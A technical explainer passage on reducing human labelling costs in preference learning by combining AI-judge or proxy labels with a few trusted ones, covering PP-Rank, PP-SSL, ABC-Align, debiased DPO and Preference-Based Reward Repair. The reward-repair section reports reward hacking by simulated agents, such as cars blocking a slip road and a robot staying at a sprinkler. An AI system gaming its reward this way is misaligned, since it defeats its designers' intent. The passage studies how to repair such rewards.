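so an answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73 per cent of comparisons. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

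Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as a constant β times the logarithm of π(answer)/π₀(answer), where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. With β = 0.1, making the preferred answer 100 times as likely as it was under the original model, while leaving the other unchanged, raises its predicted chance of winning from 50 to 61 per cent.

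### Estimating a win rate

It helps to know how much an AI judge's labels reveal about human labels before training on them. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured this in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* for the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which people prefer one model's answer to another's, counting a tie as half a win.

Their estimate is the corrected average from the restaurant example. Human labels on a random sample of answer pairs replace the ratings, and the judge's labels on every pair replace the delivery times. If the judge's mean is known exactly, the share of human labels saved is again ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Zhou and colleagues calculated this share for every pair of models with at least 100 human labels in two public datasets, Chatbot Arena (about 33,000 labels on 20 models)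 and MT Bench (about 3,360 labels on six). The table shows the average saving.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |

All the judges except GPT-4 are reward models with two or eight billion parameters. A saving of 12.2 per cent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, and one of 24.8 per cent to about 0.5.

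Part of the reason is that people disagree with each other. Suppose each model gives the better answer on half the prompts and people choose the better answer 70 per cent of the time. A judge that estimated these probabilities exactly would still save only 16 per cent of the labels, because it couldn't predict which individuals would choose the worse answer. If people chose the better answer 80 per cent of the time, the limit would be 36 per cent. Judges newer than GPT-4 may do better than the table shows, but disagreement among people limits them too.

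Fine-tuning trains the judge on existing human labels. To test whether the benefit carries over to new models, the researchers left out all comparisons involving one model, trained the judge on the rest, and measured the saving on that model. Fine-tuning nearly tripled Skywork-8B's saving on Chatbot Arena. This saving excludes the thousands of labels used for fine-tuning, so the method suits a developer who already has them and expects to evaluate many more models.

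Zhou and colleagues also repeatedly drew small samples of labels and found that the error fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. They measured error against the human average over all labelled pairs and computed the judge's mean from the same pairs, so that mean had no sampling error. A developer who estimates it from a limited set of prompts would save slightly less. They recommend predicting the saving from a small pilot, but 100 labels give only a rough estimate. If the estimated correlation is 0.35, its standard error is about 0.09, and correlations within one standard error correspond to savings of 7 to 19 per cent.

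Using GPT-4's labels alone gave a much larger error than either human labels or the corrected estimate. A cheap judge can also reduce the number of labels needed from an expensive judge, just as GPT-4 can reduce the number needed from people. When the target was GPT-4's verdict rather than a human one, using GRM-2B saved 22.8 per cent of the GPT-4 labels on Chatbot Arena.

### Ranking many models

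Public leaderboards compare dozens of models and choose which two to show each visitor. Even large leaderboards leave much of the ranking uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any true rank from 1 to 29.

Leaderboards usually focus their comparisons on close contests or on the best models, which saves labels but complicates the analysis. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because the models are good at different things. No single score per model can represent these preferences. If all three comparisons count equally, the models tie, but if the platform mostly shows A against B, A appears better than B. The ranking depends on which pairs the platform shows,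 however many labels it collects.

The proposed method, PP-Rank, divides each human label's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. It subtracts the judge's prediction for the same answers, multiplied by a weight λ, and adds λ times the judge's average prediction over a large set of prompts without human labels. HyPeR treats missing ratings similarly.

In the main experiment, the platform ranked ten models, which form 45 pairs. It chose a pair at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picked two of the current top five models. Each pair of top-five models therefore had a 9.2 per cent chance of selection, and every other pair had a 0.22 per cent chance. In 10,000 comparisons, each of these other pairs appears about 22 times, and each appearance is weighted about 41 times as heavily as a comparison between two top-five models. A judge is especially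 useful here because it can reduce the noise that these large weights amplify.

With 30,000 extra prompts labelled only by the judge, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36 per cent. Matching that accuracy without the judge would take about 56 per cent more human comparisons. A separate test measured how often the platform identified the best model. It succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when it chose pairs at random, 52 per cent when it concentrated on the undecided models, and 74 per cent when it also used the judge.

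The confidence intervals were reliable only when the method adjusted for how the platform chose the pairs. Under a rule similar to the one Arena described in 2025, the least reliable of PP-Rank's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 88 per cent of trials. The least reliable interval from ordinary prediction-powered inference, which makes no such adjustment, contained it in 17 per cent.

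The savings would probably be smaller with labels from real people. The dataset contained no human preferences, so Sargent and colleagues used a reward model to generate the labels. The reward model always labels the same pair of answers the same way, whereas people's labels vary. It may also share some of the AI judges' biases, such as favoring long answers, which would make its labels easier for the judges to predict than a person's.

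A good judge can also reduce the cost of running the models. In September 2026, prices for four models on the leaderboard ranged from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, so a platform would prefer to show the cheap ones. If the platform chooses comparisons at random, PP-Rank can calculate how rarely it can choose the expensive ones without losing precision. The table gives results from an entirely synthetic test with these prices.

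| Correlation between judge and true preference probability | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The platform can't stop asking people altogether. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a pair to people falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual rate, where quadrupling the comparisons halves the error. The AI judge's average may be wrong for that pair, and only human labels on the same pair can show by how much.

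### Correcting the gradient

Training uses labels differently from evaluation. The developer doesn't need a single average but a long series of gradients, each of which shows how to change the model's parameters to fit the labels better. For one comparison, the gradient is

(p − y) × the gradient of r₁ − r₂

where p is the model's current probability that the first answer wins, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that p is 0.6. If a person preferred the second answer, the first factor is 0.6, and the update lowers the first answer's relative score. If the judge chose the first answer, the factor is −0.4, and the update raises it. The two labels produce gradients along the same line, with different lengths and possibly opposite signs.

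A method from 2025 called PP-SSL, by Noa Shoham and colleagues, applies the usual correction to these gradients. Write H for the average gradient from n human labels, J for the average from the judge's labels on the same comparisons, and U for the average from the judge's labels on N others. PP-SSL updates the model with

H − λ(J − U)

and adjusts λ during training to keep the noise low. As in the earlier examples, the correction adds no bias, whatever the judge's faults.

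Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out what this costs. If σ² is the variance of a single human-label gradient and ρ its correlation with the judge's gradient, the variance of the combined gradient can't fall below S/n, where

S = σ²(1 − ρ²)

S is the noise in the human labels that the judge can't explain, so more judge labels don't reduce it. Frankel and colleagues also cite a related limit in evaluation, which Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

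### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align gets below this floor by letting some of the judge's bias into the gradient. It uses

aH + bU + (1 − a − b)J

With a = 1, this is PP-SSL. With a = 0 and b = 1, it is training on the judge's labels alone. If the judge's labels are unlimited, the best b turns the formula into a weighted average,

a × (corrected gradient) + (1 − a) × (judge's gradient)

so ABC-Align is a compromise between correction and substitution. Let B be the judge's bias, the difference between its average gradient and the true one. The squared error of the compromise is

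(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weight and the resulting error:

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

error = aS/n = S/(n + S/B²)

The last expression is the error that unbiased correction would have with S/B² extra human labels. If S = 1 and B² = 0.01, accepting some bias from the judge reduces the error as much as 100 extra labels would, however many the developer already has.

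| Human labels | Judge alone | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align with the best weight | Weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Accepting bias cuts the error by two-thirds with 50 labels, by about 9 per cent with 1,000, and by about 1 per cent with 10,000.

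The compromise helps most when the judge is right on average but can't predict individual choices. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer and the judge reports 0.7. Its gradient has no bias, so the developer could discard the human labels. Unbiased correction would still use them at full weight and include the noise from the 30 per cent who disagree. The compromise wouldn't help if the judge reproduced every individual label, because S would be zero and unbiased correction would already be as good as having human labels for everything.

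### Measuring the bias during training

The formula requires B, but a few human labels give only a rough estimate of it, as with the bias in predicted ratings. With S = 1 and 50 labels, the standard error of this estimate is at least √(1/50), or 0.14, which is larger than the bias of 0.1 in the example. If the true bias is 0.3 but the developer uses the weight of one third that suits a bias of 0.1, the squared error is 0.042, more than twice that of unbiased correction.

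ABC-Align starts with human labels alone and adjusts the weights a and b slightly after each update, rather than calculating them from a single estimate of B. PP-SSL sets its weight λ to make the combined gradient as short as possible. This works because changing λ leaves the average gradient the same, so a shorter gradient is less noisy. The rule can fail for ABC-Align's a, because changing a also changes the average. If the true gradient is 1 and the judge's is 0.7, using the judge alone reduces the squared length from 1 to 0.49 even without any reduction in noise.

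The remedy is to subtract 2(1 − a) times the product of the true gradient and the bias. In the example, the product is 1 × (−0.3), so with a = 0 the adjusted value is 0.49 + 0.6 = 1.09. This exceeds the original value of 1 by the squared bias, 0.09. The algorithm estimates the product by taking the gradient from one half of the human-labelled comparisons and the bias from the other half, so that the noise in the two estimates is independent.

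Frankel and colleagues prove that, over many updates, the average error approaches that of the best fixed pair of weights, which is at least as good as the best fixed version of PP-SSL. The proof assumes new human labels for every update, but the paper's first experiment, on artificial data, reused the same 50 human-labelled pairs for 2,000 updates. Averaging over updates can't remove the error that comes from having only 50 pairs. The weights also leave some bias in the gradient while a is below 1, although the paper describes a variant that gradually removes it.

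### Reward models with simulated judge errors

In the main experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final layer of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. This layer turns the model's internal features into a score. They set aside 2,000 of about 80,000 preference pairs as a test set and treated 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the rest as human-labelled. For the others, they simulated an AI judge by reversing the recorded preference at random in 5, 10 or 20 per cent of cases.

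ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations. In the hardest combination, with about 780 human labels and a judge that was wrong 20 per cent of the time, it chose the preferred answer in 77 per cent of test pairs. PP-SSL reached 70 per cent, and training on human labels alone reached 64 per cent. With the best judge, ABC-Align was more accurate with 1 per cent of the human labels than training on human labels alone was with 10 per cent.

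Random reversals are an easy error to overcome because they weaken the evidence for the better answer without favouring long answers or any other style. If the reversal rate q is known, the developer can remove the bias exactly by replacing each judge label f with (f − q)/(1 − 2q). With q = 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33, and the average over many labels is correct. The developer can estimate q to within 1.4 percentage points from about 780 paired labels. Robust DPO, a 2024 method, corrects for a known reversal rate, but Frankel and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

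It is also surprising that simply pooling human and judge labels did worse than PP-SSL at the 20 per cent error rate, because most of the random errors should average out over more than 77,000 judge labels. A limited number of updates might explain this, since every method had the same budget.

The researchers also compared the automatic rules with fixed weights, using 5 per cent human labels and a 10 per cent error rate. The results suggest that accepting bias accounts for only part of the gain.

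| Method | Best fixed weights | Automatic weights |
|---|---|---|
| PP-SSL | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ABC-Align | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The automatic versions differ by four points, but the best fixed versions differ by only two. The rest of the gap comes from the poor weight that PP-SSL's rule selects. ABC-Align's score of 0.68 here is also hard to reconcile with the 0.77 it reached with fewer human labels and a worse judge.

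### Judges with real biases

Real judges make systematic errors, so Frankel and colleagues also used labels from three small reward models. These models' disagreements with the recorded preferences depended on features such as length and formatting. A fourth judge had random weights in its final layer. The table shows accuracy with about 3,900 human labels.

| Judge | Agreement with recorded preferences | Human labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
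|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random final layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

These results are better evidence than those from the random reversals. Pooling the labels became harmful as the judge got worse, while PP-SSL never did worse than using human labels alone. ABC-Align did best with every judge.

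The strangest result is in the last row. The random judge agrees with the recorded preferences only half the time, yet it raised ABC-Align's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.71. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method shifts back towards human labels when the judge is poor. That would explain an accuracy of 0.66, as with PP-SSL, but not an improvement. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about one percentage point, so chance in the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the difference, though chance variation between training runs still could.

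A more likely cause is shrinkage: pulling a noisy estimate towards a fixed value can make it more accurate, even if the value is arbitrary. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the estimate has a variance of 0.02, multiplying the estimate by a third reduces its expected squared error from 0.02 to 0.0067. This matches the gain in the first row of the table of weights, but requires no judge. A judge whose gradient is always zero has a bias of 0.1 here, and the formula for a gives the same result for it as for an informative judge with the same bias.

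In the reward model, mixing in worthless labels may have kept the final layer from fitting chance patterns in the 3,900 human labels. Developers can usually get this effect more simply by penalising large weights or stopping training early. If the random judge's five-point gain comes from shrinking the weights, the same effect could account for up to half of the ten-point gain with the Llama judge. Without a comparison to a human-only model trained with a well-chosen weight penalty, the table can't show how much of ABC-Align's advantage comes from information in the judges' labels.

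The Qwen judge gave a better result than the more accurate Llama judge, which is also unexpected. Agreement is an imperfect measure of a judge's value, since errors concentrated on one style of answer may do more harm than scattered ones. But the difference is only two points and may be noise.

### Preference training and school mathematics

Frankel and colleagues next trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They again simulated a judge by randomly reversing 10 per cent of the preferences. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the trained model ranked the preferred answer higher.

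| Share of trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

ABC-Align did better with about 2,900 trusted labels than training on trusted labels alone did with about 17,400, so by this measure it saved more than five-sixths of them. However, the "human" labels in this test were UltraFeedback preferences, which come from an AI model's scores rather than from people. The measure also covers only how the model ranks existing answers, not whether people would prefer the answers it writes.

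The last experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method often used to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to each question (eight in this experiment) and receives a reward for each. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the answers with positive values more likely.

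The questions were grade-school mathematics problems. An automatic check of the final answer supplied the trusted reward for 5, 10 or 30 per cent of them, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. Where a question had a trusted reward, both sources scored the same eight answers to it. ABC-Align standardised the two sets of scores separately before combining their gradients, because averaging the raw scores first would give a different result. It solved 72.1 per cent of test problems with 5 per cent trusted rewards and 75.2 per cent with 30 per cent. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

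This is the most relevant test for reinforcement learning, because the model's answers change as it learns. The weights a and b that suit its early answers may not suit later ones, so the algorithm recalculated them from each new batch. It could do this because both reward sources scored the model's current answers. That is inexpensive with an automatic checker, but with human labels the developer would have to keep paying people to judge new answers throughout training.

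The experiments are weak evidence of how many human labels ABC-Align would save in practice. The models had three billion parameters, the judge errors were mostly simulated, and in two of the three language-model settings the trusted reward came from a machine. The results also come from a preprint by the method's developers. The formula gives stronger support for deliberate bias, since it predicts a large gain when labels are few and the bias is small.

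### When the human labels come from another model's answers

All the methods so far assume that the comparisons with human labels resemble the rest. Developers often have human labels only for answers that a different, older model wrote. Xia and colleagues extend the correction to this case with a method called debiased DPO (DDPO). It minimises

loss on AI labels − weighted average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

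The second part estimates the judge's bias from comparisons that have both a human label and an AI label. Each comparison's weight is the probability that the current source of answers would produce that pair, divided by the probability that the older source would. If the current source is twice as likely as the older one to produce each of the two answers, the comparison gets a weight of four.

For long answers, these weights can become extreme. If the current source gives each word of a 200-word answer 1.01 times the probability that the older source did, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 54. A few human labels can then dominate the correction and make it very noisy.

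DDPO also subtracts the whole estimated bias, which corresponds to fixing λ at 1. The best off-the-shelf judges in the win-rate study had a correlation of only about 0.35 with human labels. If the gradients from judge and human labels are equally variable and no more closely correlated than the labels themselves, 100 human labels with this correction are as informative as about 77 without it, even before any weighting. PP-SSL avoids this loss by adjusting λ.

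A second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the original model's. The judge supplies a first estimate, and weighted human labels correct it. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, which is the lowest large-sample variance possible without assuming a particular form for people's preferences. For DDPO, they prove limits on how much worse the learnt policy can be than the best one. These limits depend on the judge's bias, the accuracy of the weights and the complexity of the policy. They report that, in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, both methods performed nearly as well as training on human labels throughout.

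DIPO's guarantee is compatible with ABC-Align's lower error. The efficiency bound applies as the number of human labels grows, while ABC-Align's advantage is equivalent to a fixed number of extra labels (100 in the earlier example), so it matters less as more labels are collected. ABC-Align has the stronger case when there are only a few dozen labels and the judge is known to be nearly unbiased. Unbiased correction is much safer, and loses little precision, when there are thousands of labels or the judge's bias is unknown.

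DIPO's weights depend on the model being trained, so they change with every update. As the model moves towards answers that the older model would rarely have written, the few human-labelled answers that resemble its own receive very large weights. DIPO limits the size of the weights to keep the estimate stable, but this reintroduces some of the judge's bias. Collecting new human labels on the model's current answers would avoid the problem, but it would also add back the labelling cost that the AI judge was meant to reduce.

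## Non-expert preferences and hand-written rewards corrected by a few good labels

ABC-Align mixes cheap and trusted labels in every update. A developer can instead learn as much as possible from a proxy first, then use a few good labels to learn how the true objective differs from it. The proxy might be the preferences of non-experts or a hand-written reward function. With either proxy, saving good labels depends on the difference being simpler to learn than the objective itself.

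### Student doctors and expert doctors

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza et al., 2024) considers a language model that answers medical questions. Student doctors supply many preferences between answers, and experienced doctors supply a few. In its example, two university students wake up with headaches. A student doctor blames stress and suggests painkillers, while an expert knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. A third patient, aged 40, has a fever, nausea and back pain. The student doctor recommends rest, a healthy diet and exercise, while the expert orders a heart test. The student doctor gives the wrong advice each time but sorts the patients into the same groups as the expert.

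Pooling the two sets of labels makes little use of the expert labels. Suppose 20 per cent of student doctors and 36 per cent of experts prefer a scan to painkillers for one type of headache. With 10,000 student labels and 200 expert labels, the pooled figure is 20.3 per cent.

To do better, the developer needs the two kinds of doctor to have something in common. Write S(x) for the mix of answers that a model trained on unlimited student preferences would give to case x, and E(x) for the mix that a model trained on unlimited expert preferences would give. In slides for the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues state three conditions:

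1. Cases that the student model treats alike need similar expert answers. For some fixed number L and every pair of cases, the distance between E(x₁) and E(x₂) is at most L times the distance between S(x₁) and S(x₂).
2. The expert's answers lie within the student's range. In symbols, E(X) ⊆ S(X), where X is the set of all cases. The student model must give every expert mix to some patient, though perhaps to the wrong one.
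3. The student's range is low-dimensional. D numbers are enough to describe any mix in it, and small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the mix, and vice versa.

The distance between two mixes is the largest difference in the log probability of any answer.

The 2024 preprint is stricter because it requires the two models to treat exactly the same pairs of cases alike. Under the newer condition, students can draw needless distinctions, such as giving teachers and university students different advice for the same headache, because later training can undo them. Both versions require students to make every distinction that experts make. If S(x₁) and S(x₂) are identical, the distance between them is zero, so E(x₁) and E(x₂) must be identical too.

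Zhu and colleagues find the conditions plausible for student doctors, whose basic training covers which details of a complaint matter. They don't expect the conditions to hold for crowd workers without medical knowledge or for raters who try to mislead.

### A large proxy stage and a small expert stage

Under these conditions, the two models can share most of their parts:

S(x) = decode(encode(x))

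E(x) = decode(adapt(encode(x)))

The encoder turns a case into a short code, and the decoder turns the code into a mix of answers. (In the paper, the code consists of D + 1 proportions that add up to 1.) Only the adapter, which changes one code into another, is specific to the expert. The developer therefore trains in two stages:

1. Fit the encoder and decoder to the student preferences, using DPO.
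2. Freeze both, insert the adapter between them, and train only the adapter on the expert preferences, again using DPO.

The following example satisfies the conditions. Suppose that all doctors judge headaches by severity alone, and that a model recommends a scan as often as the doctors it was trained on prefer one. Let p be the share of student doctors who prefer a scan, which takes every value between 0 and 1 as severity rises. Experts are more cautious, and the share of them who prefer a scan is p(2 − p). For example, 36 per cent of experts prefer a scan when 20 per cent of students do, and 75 per cent when 50 per cent of students do. Headaches with the same p have the same expert share, and a small change in p changes that share by at most twice as much. Every expert share is also the student share for some more severe headache, and each share is a single number.

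The adapter then has to learn only the curve from p to p(2 − p). If the developer divides the curve into five segments and collects 40 expert labels for each, the 200 labels estimate each segment's average with a standard error of at most eight percentage points. Without the student labels, the developer might not know how a patient's record determines severity, and a record with ten features at five levels each has nearly ten million (5¹⁰) possible combinations.

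The conference slides use a different example, with five features, three possible answers and D = 1. The student's log probabilities are a fifth of the expert's, apart from normalization. When the expert model gives the answers probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the student model gives them 49, 31 and 20 per cent. The student ranks the answers correctly but its probabilities are far too even, so the adapter only has to sharpen them.

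The main theorem gives a number of expert comparisons that is enough to keep the gap between the loss on the expert labels and the loss on new cases below ε. Apart from constants and a term for the required confidence, it is

(D/ε²) × (cL√D/ε)^D × log(c√D/ε)

L now measures how steep the adapter is, and c depends on how steep the decoder is. Learning from expert preferences alone gives a similar formula, with D replaced by D′, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the question. Because the dimension is in the exponent, lowering it from D′ to D can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

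The formula is a poor guide to how many labels to collect, because it gives upper limits for the hardest adapters that the assumptions allow. With ε = 0.1 and steepness constants of 1, the limit is about 660,000 expert comparisons for D = 1 and about 2.7 billion for D = 2. Without student labels, the corresponding limit is over 10³⁵ for D′ = 10. A developer who knows that the curve has a simple shape needs far fewer comparisons. Learning from experts alone may also be easier than its limit suggests, because a language model may already represent similar complaints in similar ways.

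The theorem also assumes that the first stage recovers the encoder and decoder exactly, which is reasonable only if student labels are very plentiful. The 2024 preprint contains no experiments.

### When the student misses a distinction

Now suppose that half the patients have headaches on waking and half in the evening. Student doctors ignore the timing and prefer a scan 20 per cent of the time in both groups, whereas experts prefer one for 90 per cent of the morning headaches and 10 per cent of the evening ones. The encoder has learnt only from students, so it may give both groups the same code. If it does, the adapter must give both the same answer and can do no better than recommend a scan half the time.

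This is wrong by 40 percentage points for every patient, and more expert labels reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error. A developer who ignored the student labels and bought 25 expert labels for each group could estimate both figures with a standard error of six points.

A distinction that students make only weakly is also hard to use. If students prefer a scan for 21 per cent of morning headaches and 20 per cent of evening ones, the code contains the distinction, but the adapter has to turn a one-point difference into an 80-point difference, which multiplies any error in the code by 80. Measuring each student share to within 0.3 points takes about 18,000 student labels per group.

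Zhu and colleagues suggest using their conditions to guide how proxy data is collected. Here, the developer could give student doctors a checklist that includes the time of day. Another remedy is to give the adapter the patient's record as well as the code. It could then learn the missing distinction from expert labels, but it would need more of them.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

The errors in a hand-written reward are usually more specific. Suppose an engineer wants self-driving cars to help traffic flow smoothly where a slip road joins a motorway, and rewards them for the average speed of all vehicles. This reward is right about most driving, but the cars learn to block the slip road, which it scores far too highly because the traffic already on the motorway then moves at full speed.

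Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g(state, action, next state)

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with g at zero and also needs a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. It then repeats a loop:

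1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run is better in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Refit g to all the preferences collected so far.

A correction to the hand-written reward can usually fit a preference in many ways. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points to a run that blocks the slip road and 6 to an ordinary run, but a person prefers the ordinary run. The correction can raise the ordinary run by more than 4 points or lower the blocking run by more than 4. PBRR favours lowering the blocking run, by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss. The first applies to pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly, and is proportional to the squared correction to each run. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and penalises only corrections to the preferred run. Both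 penalties shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

Raising the reward of the preferred run can leave the agent stuck in poor behavior. In one test, a robot has to water all the tomatoes in a grid, and the reference policy visits only three of them. Early on, people usually prefer the reference runs. If the correction doesn't also penalize bad runs, it adds reward to whatever the reference policy does, so the robot copies that policy and leaves the other tomatoes dry. Lowering the reward of bad runs leaves the hand-written reward for the other tomatoes intact.

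A small example shows how many reward observations this approach can save and how it can fail. An agent has four options, and the reference policy always chooses C.

| Option | Hand-written reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The agent first chooses A. A person prefers C to A, so the correction lowers A's reward to below 5, and the agent switches to B. If B is the best option, the agent has found it with one comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, comparing options at random takes n/2 comparisons on average for n options.

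In the second case, D is the best option, but the agent never tries it. The person prefers B to C, as the hand-written reward predicts, so PBRR leaves the reward unchanged. PBRR therefore works best when the hand-written reward overvalues bad options, and can fail to correct it when it undervalues good ones.

### Which runs to compare

The paper's regret guarantee applies to a version of PBRR that can escape such traps. Before each comparison, this version lists the policies that could still be the best, given the preferences so far. It then finds the most informative pair on the list, which is the two policies that differ most in features whose value is still uncertain. It compares the current and reference policies if both are on the list and comparing them is more than 1/C₁ times as informative as comparing that pair, where C₁ is a constant of at least 1. Otherwise it compares the most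 informative pair.

If a run's true return is a weighted sum of d known features, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the regret over T rounds grows at most as

C₁ × d × √T

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds therefore double the limit on total regret and halve the limit on regret per round. This proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, and a second theorem gives a longer bound, also proportional to √T, for when it doesn't.

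The bound matches that of an earlier method that starts without a hand-written reward. It contains no term for the quality of the hand-written reward, so it is the same however bad that reward is. It shows that PBRR need not do much worse than learning from scratch, but any evidence that PBRR saves labels has to come from the experiments.

Finding the most informative pair is impractical for neural networks, so the experiments always compare the current policy with the reference policy. The √T bound doesn't cover this version. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if two successive rounds of training give the same policy, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This also rules out reward hacking as one theory of correlated proxies defines it. The result holds because people have already compared the repeated policy with the reference policy, and the repaired reward is consistent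 with their preferences. If they had preferred the reference runs, training on the repaired reward would have produced a different policy.

This proof assumes that people make no mistakes, that they judge how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and that they compare every possible pair of runs. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, and doing as well as a poor reference policy is a weak result.

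### Results on four tasks

The experiments used four simulated tasks in which earlier researchers had found reward hacking. The last column is the number of preferences collected in the first two rounds.

| Task | Problem with the hand-written reward | Resulting behaviour | Preferences per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 | 722 |
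| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Cars block the slip road | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Policy saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Policy keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR had much higher true returns than every alternative in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran the main methods with nine random seeds each. PBRR was significantly better than all the others in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of preferences.

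Learning from scratch was also unstable. After about 1,800 preferences in the tomato task, the learnt reward function rewarded the robot whenever it entered a tomato square, because people always preferred runs that visited more of these squares. The robot then stayed on one square to collect the reward repeatedly. The hand-written reward already specified that only the first visit counts.

Both parts of PBRR contributed to these results. With the ordinary preference loss, it was less stable and earned lower returns in all four tasks. Adding PBRR's loss to other repair methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic task. Even an untrained network with random weights worked about as well as the original reference policy. But with a random hand-written reward, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task.

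It is hard to tell from the preference counts how much work a person would have to do, because a computer generated all the labels from the true reward. In the tomato task, the 361 preferences in a round came from comparing each of 19 runs with each of 19 others. A person with consistent preferences could supply the same information by sorting the 38 runs, which takes at most 165 comparisons. However, the counts omit the preferences the researchers used to choose network sizes and training settings. Some of those preferences involved runs of a policy trained on the true reward, which a practitioner wouldn't have.

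PBRR can also restore a distinction that the proxy leaves out entirely, as it did with the political cost of lockdowns. Zhu and colleagues' adapter receives only a code learnt from the proxy, whereas PBRR's correction takes the state and the action as input, so it can penalise strict rules at low infection rates. If the recorded state doesn't contain what people object to, however, PBRR can't restore the distinction either. The correction also has a larger input to learn from, since the state in the pandemic task has 312 numbers, and this may be one reason why the experiment used so many preferences.

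### Checking the assumptions with few labels

A developer can look for a distinction that student doctors miss without knowing what it is. The developer picks 40 cases that the student model treats alike and asks two experts about each one independently. If experts are evenly divided on every case, the two will agree about half the time. Suppose instead that half the cases are morning headaches, for which 90 per cent of experts want a scan, and half are evening headaches, for which 10 per cent do. The two will then agree 82 per cent of the time. The standard error is about eight points, so 80 labels are enough to reveal that the students are missing something. The experts' explanations may then show which detail matters.

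Milder omissions are much harder to detect. If the figures are 70 and 30 per cent, the experts agree 58 per cent of the time, and detecting the omission reliably takes about 300 cases, or 600 labels.

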